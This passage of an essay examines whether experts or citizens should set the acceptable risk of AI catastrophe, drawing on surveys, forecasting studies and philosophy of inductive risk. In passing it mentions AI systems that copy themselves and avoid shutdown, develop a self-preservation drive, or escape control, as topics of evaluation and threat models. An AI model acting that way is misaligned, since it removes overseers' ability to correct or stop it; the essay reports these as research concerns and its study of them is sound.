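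The calculation also ignores consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help, yet by this calculation a gamble with people's lives would be acceptable if total expected utility were positive, even if those people had refused it. Requiring everyone's agreement is unworkable, since one person could then block a technology that might cure millions. A vote or a citizens' assembly could substitute for individual consent, which is a reason to involve the public even if lay people would not choose a better cutoff than economists.

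F partly accounts for irreversibility because it counts the generations that extinction would prevent. Grey and Segerie (2025) also point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could recover from a disaster that harmed a tenth of the world's population and build better safeguards afterwards, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. That makes waiting more valuable. At a 10 percent risk, the simple formula favors the gamble, because it is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and doing without AI is worth 1. Suppose a delay for safety research would cut the risk to 2 percent and reduce the benefits by 0.05. Waiting would then be worth 1.42, making it the best choice, but the formula doesn't include it. This is a fault of the formula and not of expected-utility calculations in general, which could include waiting as a third option. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out both delay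 and spending on safety.

Jones acknowledges that his models also leave out any added harm from extinction itself, which is harder to fix. They treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

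### The case that the dispute is about facts

All this may matter less than it seems if people disagree mainly about the probability. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and the published estimates are very far apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. Every cutoff in the table above lies between these two figures, so whichever row and column the two agreed on, LeCun would still take the gamble and Yampolskiy would refuse.

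The shared horror of extinction adds little support to this argument. It shows that people rank the outcomes in the same order, but a cutoff for acceptable risk depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. People who all dread extinction may differ greatly over how much medical progress they would give up to make it less likely. The argument depends instead on how large the factual gap is and whether it really comes from beliefs about the world.

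The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to answer this question through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to discover why. The Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change their minds.

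At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Predictions about the next few years do not explain it either. One of the best short-term questions for explaining the gap was whether independent testers would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer to a top question of this kind would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

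The two sides agreed on several large points. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. They differed mainly over speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

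The Forecasting Research Institute found different assumptions behind the two groups' numbers. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. Worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when large mammals disappeared after humans reached new continents. These assumptions are judgments about which evidence to trust when none of it is direct, rather than moral values or facts that someone could look up.

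The study shows that a large factual disagreement exists and survives long discussion. But the Institute recruited people because they disagreed about the probability and then asked them about probabilities, so the study could not have revealed whether they also disagreed about how much risk to accept.

Comparing the two medians with Jones's cutoffs shows roughly when that second disagreement would matter. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover everything AI might do by 2100, including the collapse of civilisation, and not one decision to build a model. At 0.12 percent, the gamble passes every cutoff in the table. To reject it in the earlier example, someone would have to value future generations at more than about 415 times the present. At 20 percent, the gamble passes only if γ is about 1 or AI halves the death rate. Values therefore influence the decision much more for people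 who accept the worried group's estimate than for most people who accept the sceptics'.

### What experts disagree about when they argue

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked directly for value disagreements in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They used several large language models to split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the disagreements from which the others followed.

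On average, 40 percent of these root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and only 11 percent values. Two of the guests, LeCun and Yampolskiy, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from failures.

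The method can detect value judgments even when speakers leave them unstated. Because speakers often take their own values for granted, Koçak and colleagues had the language models fill in unstated premises, and more than 40 percent of the value judgments they found were unstated. The method also found more value judgments where one would expect them, in a debate about AI companions, where they made up about a third of the disagreements between guests. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that chatbots can reduce loneliness but thought real human company preferable.

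The choice of conclusions is a bigger problem. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligent AI is effectively impossible. Both conclusions are about how large the danger is, so it isn't surprising that the premises were mostly factual. A debate over whether to accept a 5 percent risk in return for cures for cancer might have produced a different mix of factual and value premises.

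Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people will always be able to switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other experts saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Despite these differences, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

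The experts who saw AI as a tool also knew less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research, but it is just as likely that people who were already worried went on to read about it. When Field gave respondents one of four short articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

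Field's results also show a correlation between beliefs and preferences. Respondents who wanted people to build human-level AI soon were more confident about the off switch than respondents who wanted nobody ever to build it. Their confidence may have made them keen to proceed, or the reverse. One survey statement, that such AI was too far away "to be worth worrying about", combined a belief with a preference. Someone could agree because they expected it in 2100, or because they expected it in 2040 but didn't care much about something that far ahead.

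### Gun policy experts

None of these studies measured both what experts expected and how much they cared about each outcome. RAND, an American research organisation, measured both for gun policy. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) surveyed 173 experts in 2016 and 2020 about 19 policies, such as background checks on all buyers and letting people carry guns without a permit. The experts rated how good each policy was and estimated its effect on ten outcomes, including murders, suicides, hunting, privacy and the right to bear arms.

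Among the experts, 26 favoured permissive gun laws and 147 favoured restrictive ones. The two groups also disagreed about the facts. The median expert in the permissive group thought that getting a gun legally makes the owner 25 percent less likely to be murdered, while the median expert in the restrictive group thought it makes the owner 10 percent more likely to be murdered.

Smart and colleagues then did something like the Denver calculation in reverse. They knew which policies the experts preferred and what effects the experts expected, so they could infer how much weight the experts gave each outcome. One set of weights predicted the opinions of both camps well, which they reasoned would not happen if the camps wanted different things. The correlation between predicted and actual opinions was 0.87, and it rose only to 0.88 when each camp had its own weights. Both camps cared most about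 reducing gun murders, followed by gun suicides.

This is the best evidence that people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute can share most of their aims, but it has two weaknesses that also matter for AI. One is that it may count disagreements about values as disagreements about effects. Both camps expected limits on the number of guns a person can buy to have little or no effect on crime, but the median permissive expert saw the limits as a serious threat to the right to bear arms, while the median restrictive expert saw no threat. The analysis counts this as a disagreement about effects. But nobody can measure a threat to a right the way they measure a murder rate, and the experts may really have disagreed about what the right is for. An argument over whether AI threatens human freedom could hide a disagreement about values in the same way.

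The other weakness is that experts may adjust their estimates to fit the policies they already like. Smart and colleagues say their results cannot rule this out. An expert who opposes gun control for other reasons might sincerely come to believe that it doesn't save lives. Someone who loves new technology might likewise find low estimates of AI risk more convincing. People would then disagree about the facts partly because of their values, and better evidence might not end the disagreement.

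The evidence suggests that experts who argue about extinction from AI disagree mostly about how likely it is. That weakens the division-of-labour argument as an account of what citizens can contribute. But the evidence doesn't show that the public shares the experts' values. AI researchers and podcast guests are an unusual group, and many have chosen to spend their lives developing the technology or warning against it.

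### Preferences that people form while answering

Even if everyone agreed on one estimate of the risk, citizens might not have a settled tolerance for it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued in *Knowing What You Want* (1980) that people have clear preferences about familiar things but often have none about unfamiliar risks. When asked about such a risk, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question might have produced a different preference.

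Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown this with simple bets. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize and another a low chance of a large prize. When asked which bet they would rather play, many people chose the safer one, but they set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Choosing made them focus mainly on the chance of winning, and pricing on the size of the prize. Gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino did the same.

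This goes further than the effect Dahl described, in which rewording the options for fighting an epidemic changed people's choices. In that case, one might hope to find out what people really wanted by correcting the wording. If Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein are right, people may have no definite preference to find. Jones's simpler model suggests how this could happen with AI. A citizen might accept 40 years of rapid growth at a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, but reject the same growth when the risk is described as a 33 percent chance of extinction over the whole period. Both describe the same gamble, and neither answer is obviously the citizen's true opinion.

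A constructed preference need not be arbitrary. People can consider a risk in several forms, notice that their answers conflict, and work out which reasons they still accept. To do that, the citizen in this example has to see that a small annual risk accumulates, and would also want to know whether the growth would come with longer lives and whether waiting would make the AI safer. This supports Brennan's point that choosing values takes factual knowledge, though the citizen doesn't need to know how to train a model.

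## Do value judgments enter a scientific estimate of risk?

A citizen who weighs a 1 percent annual risk against the benefits of AI relies on someone else for the estimate. According to premise 3 of the division-of-labour argument, experts can supply that figure without first deciding what risk is acceptable. The premise draws on the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a scientific claim. Philosophers have attacked the ideal since the 1950s, mainly with the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm each error would do.

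### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner began by setting aside two familiar arguments, that scientists make value judgments when they choose what to study and that, being human, they have biases. Defenders of the ideal can reply that the choice of topic comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. Rudner wanted to show that values belong to scientific reasoning itself:

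1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

For example, a manufacturer should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that level of certainty high enough.

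Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level. At the usual 5 percent level, a test will report an effect about one time in twenty when there is none. A scientist may use that level out of habit, without thinking about anyone's welfare. This doesn't refute Rudner's claim, which is about what it takes to justify the choice. If scientists really must accept or reject hypotheses, the rest of the argument is hard to dispute.

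### The cost of each error

A short calculation makes step 4 exact. Suppose an evaluator must tell a regulator that a new AI model is either dangerous or safe, with no other answer allowed. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous. A false alarm, or false positive, costs C_FP, which includes the benefits people lose when the regulator blocks a safe model. A miss, or false negative, costs C_FN. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected costs are:

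- calling the model dangerous: (1 − p) × C_FP
- calling it safe: p × C_FN

Acting on the danger is right when the second cost is greater than the first, which happens when

p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Probability above which to act |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% |

An evaluator who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous should call it "safe" if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and "dangerous" if a miss is 99 times as bad.

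Jones's cutoff for gambling on AI is a special case of this formula. Forgoing a successful AI means losing U1 − U0, and extinction means losing U0, so the cutoff is (U1 − U0)/U1, which equals 1 − U0/U1. An evaluator who can only answer "dangerous" or "safe" therefore cannot answer without a risk tolerance, which the division-of-labour argument was supposed to leave to citizens.

### Jeffrey's reply

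In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor must decide whether to inject it into children, and a vet whether to inject it into pet monkeys. The evidence that the batch is safe might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares it clean or contaminated will mislead one of them. If the scientist applied the strictest standard for everybody, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is contaminated, the doctor and the vet can each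 decide whether that risk is acceptable. In the same way, an AI model might be safe enough for a laboratory with no internet connection but too dangerous for public release.

Jeffrey's proposal is the purest form of the division-of-labour argument. Experts supply p, the left side of the formula, and citizens supply the costs on the right. Jeffrey acknowledged that this needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that the most influential statisticians of the time thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified. He also acknowledged that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

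One alternative for cases without probabilities was the minimax rule, under which people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but had no account of when it is. A regulator without a trustworthy probability of an AI disaster still needs one.

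### Is a probability also a hypothesis?

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who assigns a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it, although he did not think they could save Rudner's account of science.

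Rudner's reply is unconvincing as a point of logic. Being 2 percent confident of something is different from accepting the statement "2 percent is the correct level of confidence". If the evaluator finds 1 percent and 3 percent equally plausible, she can use the average, 2 percent, without accepting either figure. The formula requires only that average for a single decision.

The reply is stronger as a point about practice. Somebody has to decide that 1 and 3 percent are the figures worth considering, that the tests have gone on long enough, and that the result is ready to publish. An evaluator can spend a day or a year checking, and how much checking is enough depends on what would happen if people relied on a wrong number. Rudner raised the same issue about accepting a hypothesis.

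### Douglas and the rats

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas looks for these choices earlier in the research, before there is a probability to report. Scientists choose a method, a way to record what they see, and assumptions for interpreting it. She argues that they should consider the harm a wrong choice could do to people, just as we expect drivers to consider what might happen if they misjudge a bend.

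Her best example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, left a fourth group unexposed, and then examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Regulators in Maine weakened the state's water-quality standards based on an industry-sponsored re-examination that made dioxin look less dangerous.

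Suppose a pathologist examines 50 slides, of which 10 clearly show cancer, 30 clearly do not, and 10 are borderline. The cancer rate is 20 percent if she counts the borderline slides as healthy and 40 percent if she counts them as cancerous. The first policy risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen, and the second risks needless regulation. A statistician who received only the final count could not calculate the rate under the other policy.

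AI evaluators also have to classify borderline cases. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 opportunities to copy itself onto another computer. In 297 trials it clearly doesn't try, and in three the logs are ambiguous. If none of the three counts as an attempt, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate of attempts is about 1 percent. If all three count, the limit is about 2.6 percent. The evaluator also chooses how many trials to run. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a single attempt. A panel estimating the probability of a disaster might start from these figures, though none of them is itself that probability.

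Douglas argues that scientists can't always deal with the uncertainty in each choice by estimating it and carrying it through to the final result. For example, studies of causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong. She also repeats Rudner's point that error estimates contain further judgments, and says that, as far as she knew, his critics had not addressed it. Jeffrey had in fact addressed it, though his answer did not satisfy him.

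Douglas, in *Values in Social Science*, distinguishes two roles for values to address the worry that admitting them lets scientists find whatever they would like to be true. Values can play an indirect role by helping scientists decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given how bad each error would be. Douglas rules out a direct role, in which a scientist treats wanting a result as a reason to believe it. Her example of this abuse is the psychologist Cyril Burt, who was so sure that intelligence is inherited that he invented data on separated twins.

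The distinction is sound in principle but hard to enforce. Two evaluators might both count the three ambiguous logs as harmless and submit the same report, one because she thinks a false alarm would have serious consequences and the other because he wants his employer to be able to sell the model.

*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Douglas's advice invites people to politicise science further. Douglas discusses an air-pollution case in which the remedy is cheap, so officials would probably adopt it even on uncertain evidence. What an adviser should do is much less clear when the remedy is expensive and would help some groups but harm others. This is a good reason not to let advisers rely on their own values, but it does not show that they can give advice without relying on any values.

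*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) describes how, in practice, scientists and policymakers try to appear value-free by pretending that they can leave all consideration of the consequences of error to risk management. The dioxin slides show that they cannot, because the officials who weighed the consequences received a cancer rate that already depended on how somebody had classified the borderline cases.

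### Betz's defence of hedging

Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid these choices by making weaker claims. Instead of a single cancer rate, the pathologist can report that the rate is between 20 and 40 percent, depending on how one reads the borderline slides. Scientists can also run several models instead of one, state their results conditionally ("if we assume this, we find that"), or say only that an outcome is possible. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", which everyone rightly treats as a fact when making decisions. In the extreme case, they can say that they don't know.

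He wants this for democratic reasons. He argues that if moral assumptions shape scientific findings, a few experts help set goals that a society's legitimate institutions should set.

Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, scientists should just report that they understand a process poorly. As understanding improves, they may say whether a quantity will rise or fall, then give its order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full probability distribution. The option of admitting ignorance also answers Rudner's regress, since a plain admission of ignorance is unlikely to be wrong.

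Betz is right that scientists have more options than accepting a claim, rejecting it or giving a single probability. A hedged report can settle a decision. Suppose an evaluator can say only that a model has between a 0.01 and 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a regulator thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for treating the model as dangerous is 50 percent, and the whole range falls below it. But if the regulator thinks a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 percent, which lies inside the range. The regulator then has to judge which part of the range is more credible, which the evaluator has declined to do.

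Mathias Frisch argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2020) that hedging can violate a duty not to pass the buck, because scientists should sometimes give their scientific judgment. This objection is strongest when the hedge leaves a claim with almost no content. For example, "This model could possibly cause a disaster" is true of almost any powerful model, and citizens who heard nothing else would have to estimate the risk themselves, with far less knowledge than scientists have.

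Betz's standard of certainty also depends on values. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because, as Douglas notes, we think it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. No plausible view of how bad an error would be affects whether we should accept a claim about the size of Africa, but it can matter for a risk estimate such as 0.01 to 10 percent. If the evaluator is 99 percent sure that the range contains the right answer, the remaining 1 percent chance of error may be too much when the bar for acting is 0.1 percent. She could widen the range, but that would make it less useful.

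### Steele on what policymakers can use

Scientists can hedge as much as the evidence requires only if their audience will accept the result. Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers must make value judgments because of the form in which they have to communicate. An adviser's beliefs may be finely graded or vague, but officials want one of a few standard categories. To choose a category, she has to consider which error would be worse.

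Suppose a regulator defines "low" risk as below 1 percent, "moderate" as 1 to 10 percent and "high" as above 10 percent. An evaluator whose estimate is 0.8 percent can write "low" without making a new value judgment, because the definition already covers that figure. But if her estimates run from 0.5 to 3 percent, they span "low" and "moderate". Calling the risk "low" might lead the regulator to drop precautions that people need, and calling it "moderate" might delay a harmless product.

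Betz could reply that she should write "low to moderate". Whether she may depends on the institution, and many require a plain answer. An evaluator testing a model against a capability threshold, for example, can explain her doubts in an appendix, but she must still report that the model has or hasn't crossed it. Steele's argument therefore succeeds where the rules allow only a few answers, and such rules are common in AI.

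Steele also revives Rudner's claim about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. A person can be privately unsure without settling on any figure, but other people will act on an official figure, so the adviser who issues it has to decide whether it is good enough for that use.

The exchange weakens premise 3 but does not refute it. Values influence how experts classify evidence, when they stop testing and what they report, but it doesn't follow that experts can reach any answer they like. In the dioxin example, no reasonable treatment of the borderline slides gives a cancer rate of 5 percent or 70 percent. Experts can also show how the answer changes under different choices, which gives citizens back part of the decision.

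Schroeder, in *Thinking about Values in Science*, reports that philosophers of science now broadly agree that good science involves moral or political value judgments, and identifies two standards for assessing them. The ethical standard asks whether the values are morally right, and the political standard asks whether they are legitimate to use on the public's behalf. The argument that the public should participate because facts and values are entangled depends on the political standard, because if scientists only had to use the correct values, a wise evaluator could do so without consulting anyone.

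### Price's "Big Bang, Low Bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) drew a practical rule from inductive risk, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this as familiar as "correlation is not causation", because he thought well-qualified people kept forgetting it. His main target was a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price, who did not claim to know that the doomsday warnings were right, objected that the editors had dismissed leading specialists without being nearly certain enough that they were wrong.

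His historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the parts, had warned of this and spent hours the day before arguing against the launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, whereas engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

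By the error-cost formula, a 1 in 100 risk is too high if losing the shuttle would be more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and with seven deaths it surely would be. At 1 in 100,000, the loss would have to be more than 99,999 times as bad to justify waiting. NASA did not need an unusually low threshold for delay to see that a 1 in 100 risk was a reason to wait, so the example shows the danger of a bad estimate at least as clearly as the danger of setting the threshold too high.

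Price suggests commercial aviation as a better guide for AI. Airlines have about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The comparison shows how cautious people are when far fewer lives are at stake, but it doesn't establish the limit. By the formula, a limit of 1 in 10 million is right only if a miss is about 10 million times as bad as a false alarm, and Price doesn't estimate how bad a false alarm would be. A per-flight figure is also hard to apply to a technology that people might develop only once.

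Price switches between the threshold for taking a risk seriously and the threshold for acceptable risk, although the two can be very different. Suppose a disaster would be 999 times as bad as needlessly banning a model, so that a ban is justified once the probability of disaster reaches 0.1 percent. If a safety study would be a thousandth as bad as the needless ban and would reliably reveal the danger in time, the study is justified at a probability of about 1 in a million. Price's rule is most convincing as a reason to investigate. Stopping development is a separate decision because the losses could be far larger.

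One objection is that such a rule would forbid almost everything, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger gets money by making an implausibly large promise. Price replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, which gives specialists' warnings more weight than a stranger's fantasy. Price adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

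The second answer works as long as those probabilities deserve some trust, but it doesn't defend the rule when the probability really is minute. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (David Frank, 2017) examines how economists dealt with the same difficulty in climate change. Martin Weitzman had shown that, under certain assumptions about extreme outcomes, a cautious society should pay an unlimited amount to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. To avoid this absurd result, he suggested putting a finite value on civilisation. In the error-cost formula, this keeps C_FN from becoming infinite, which would set the bar at zero. Someone has to make a moral choice about what that finite value should be.

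Leaving catastrophe out is no more neutral than including it. Frank reports a study that included extreme outcomes and estimated the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $224 to $445. The comparable estimate from US officials, who used the same economic model, was about $43. Part of the gap comes from how much weight each calculation gave to the future, so it can't be attributed to extreme outcomes alone.

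Requiring only a low probability before acting can also favour taking risks. In Jeffrey's paper, Socrates must decide whether to search for knowledge that may be unobtainable. If success is worth 1,000 times as much as the effort saved by giving up, he should search even when the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000. An enthusiast could similarly argue that a small chance of AI curing most diseases justifies building it. Price's rule doesn't settle this dispute, because giving up an enormous benefit would also be a serious mistake.

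### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Deciding which outcomes count as "catastrophic" is a value judgment, as Frank points out. This point belongs to a second argument against the value-free ideal, made by Hilary Putnam and John Dupré, which is about language and would apply even if scientists were never uncertain. Suppose an evaluator knew for sure that a model would persuade ten million people to give up their friends for chatbots. She would face no inductive risk, but she would still have to decide whether to call the result a harm. Betz says explicitly that his defence of hedging does not answer this argument.

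Dupré's *Fact and Value* points out that the sentence "Sam is a violent little boy" describes what Sam does and also criticises him, and probably his parents. A psychologist could try to remove the criticism by defining a violent child as one who commits more than five aggressive acts an hour. Dupré replies that people want such a measure only because they care about violence, and would have no use for it if it stopped tracking what they care about.

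A company could define a "safe" model as one that gives prohibited answers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, and an evaluator could check this without making a moral judgment. But the public will take "safe" to mean "safe enough", which is a value judgment. One prohibited answer in 10,000 may be acceptable if the answer is a rude joke, but far too many if it explains how to make a biological weapon.

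This argument has limits. Dupré accepts that facts and values differ to some extent, and that some statements are purely factual, such as that electrons have a negative charge. Evaluative words are also not always a defect. Douglas mentions that when sociologists began writing about "wife battering" in the 1970s, the term helped them see patterns of behaviour and harm, and led to changes such as women's shelters.

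Experts can avoid much of the problem by not using words like "safe" and "harm" when they report to citizens. "A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths" leaves the evaluation to the audience, as the division-of-labour argument requires. But experts still have to choose which things to count, as Dupré shows with the example of inflation. If food becomes more expensive while air travel becomes cheaper, the average price may not change, yet people too poor to fly are worse off. A statistician has to decide whose purchases the index should follow, and that depends on whether the index is meant to protect pensioners or, say, to save taxpayers money. A panel that measures the effects of AI has to make similar choices, which supports the National Research Council's 1996 advice to involve the people affected before the analysis.

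## Where do values enter estimates of AI catastrophe?

A widely reported estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent. Reporting this result as a 5 percent chance of extinction involves several choices. Some are value judgments, while other problems with the figure come from ignorance or bias.

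### What counts as a catastrophe

The headline mentions only extinction, but the question also covers disempowerment. Suppose two researchers each give a 1 percent chance to extinction and a 9 percent chance to a future in which AI systems permanently run every government while people live long and comfortable lives. If only one of them thinks this future is about as bad as extinction, that researcher will answer 10 percent and the other 1 percent, although they agree on every fact. Readers of the results could not tell this difference in values from a disagreement about what AI will do.

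Experts who ask about lesser catastrophes must decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 experts estimated how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, an average probability of 21.5 percent if governments and companies took no new precautions. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but used stricter definitions, such as 800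 million deaths. Different people took part, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion is a moral judgment. If the two were equally bad, each death would count for $100,000, less than half the value Jones assumed for one year of an American's life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. A citizen who hears only that the chance of catastrophe is 21.5 percent cannot tell how much of that chance comes from outcomes in which people die.

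Estimates also depend on what kind of process counts as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and he means a single decisive event rather than a combination of bad ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this view neglects an accumulative route, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

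Whether harms can accumulate in this way is a factual question, but a forecaster who counts only decisive events rules out the possibility without investigating it. Propaganda and surveillance then look irrelevant to the worst dangers. Forecasters who do count accumulated harms have to decide when to attribute a collapse to AI, for example if a pandemic brought down a society that AI had already weakened.

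Many estimates refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on a view of what is valuable. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. The "Levels of AGI" framework excludes physical tasks.

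An estimate of the chance of disaster within ten years of AGI covers different years depending on how AGI is defined. Grace and colleagues found that even similar definitions can give very different dates. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap between the two dates.

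### With or without intervention

Researchers answered the question about extinction without being told whether to assume that governments would regulate AI. Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They surveyed people who came to a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match before and after the event, the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

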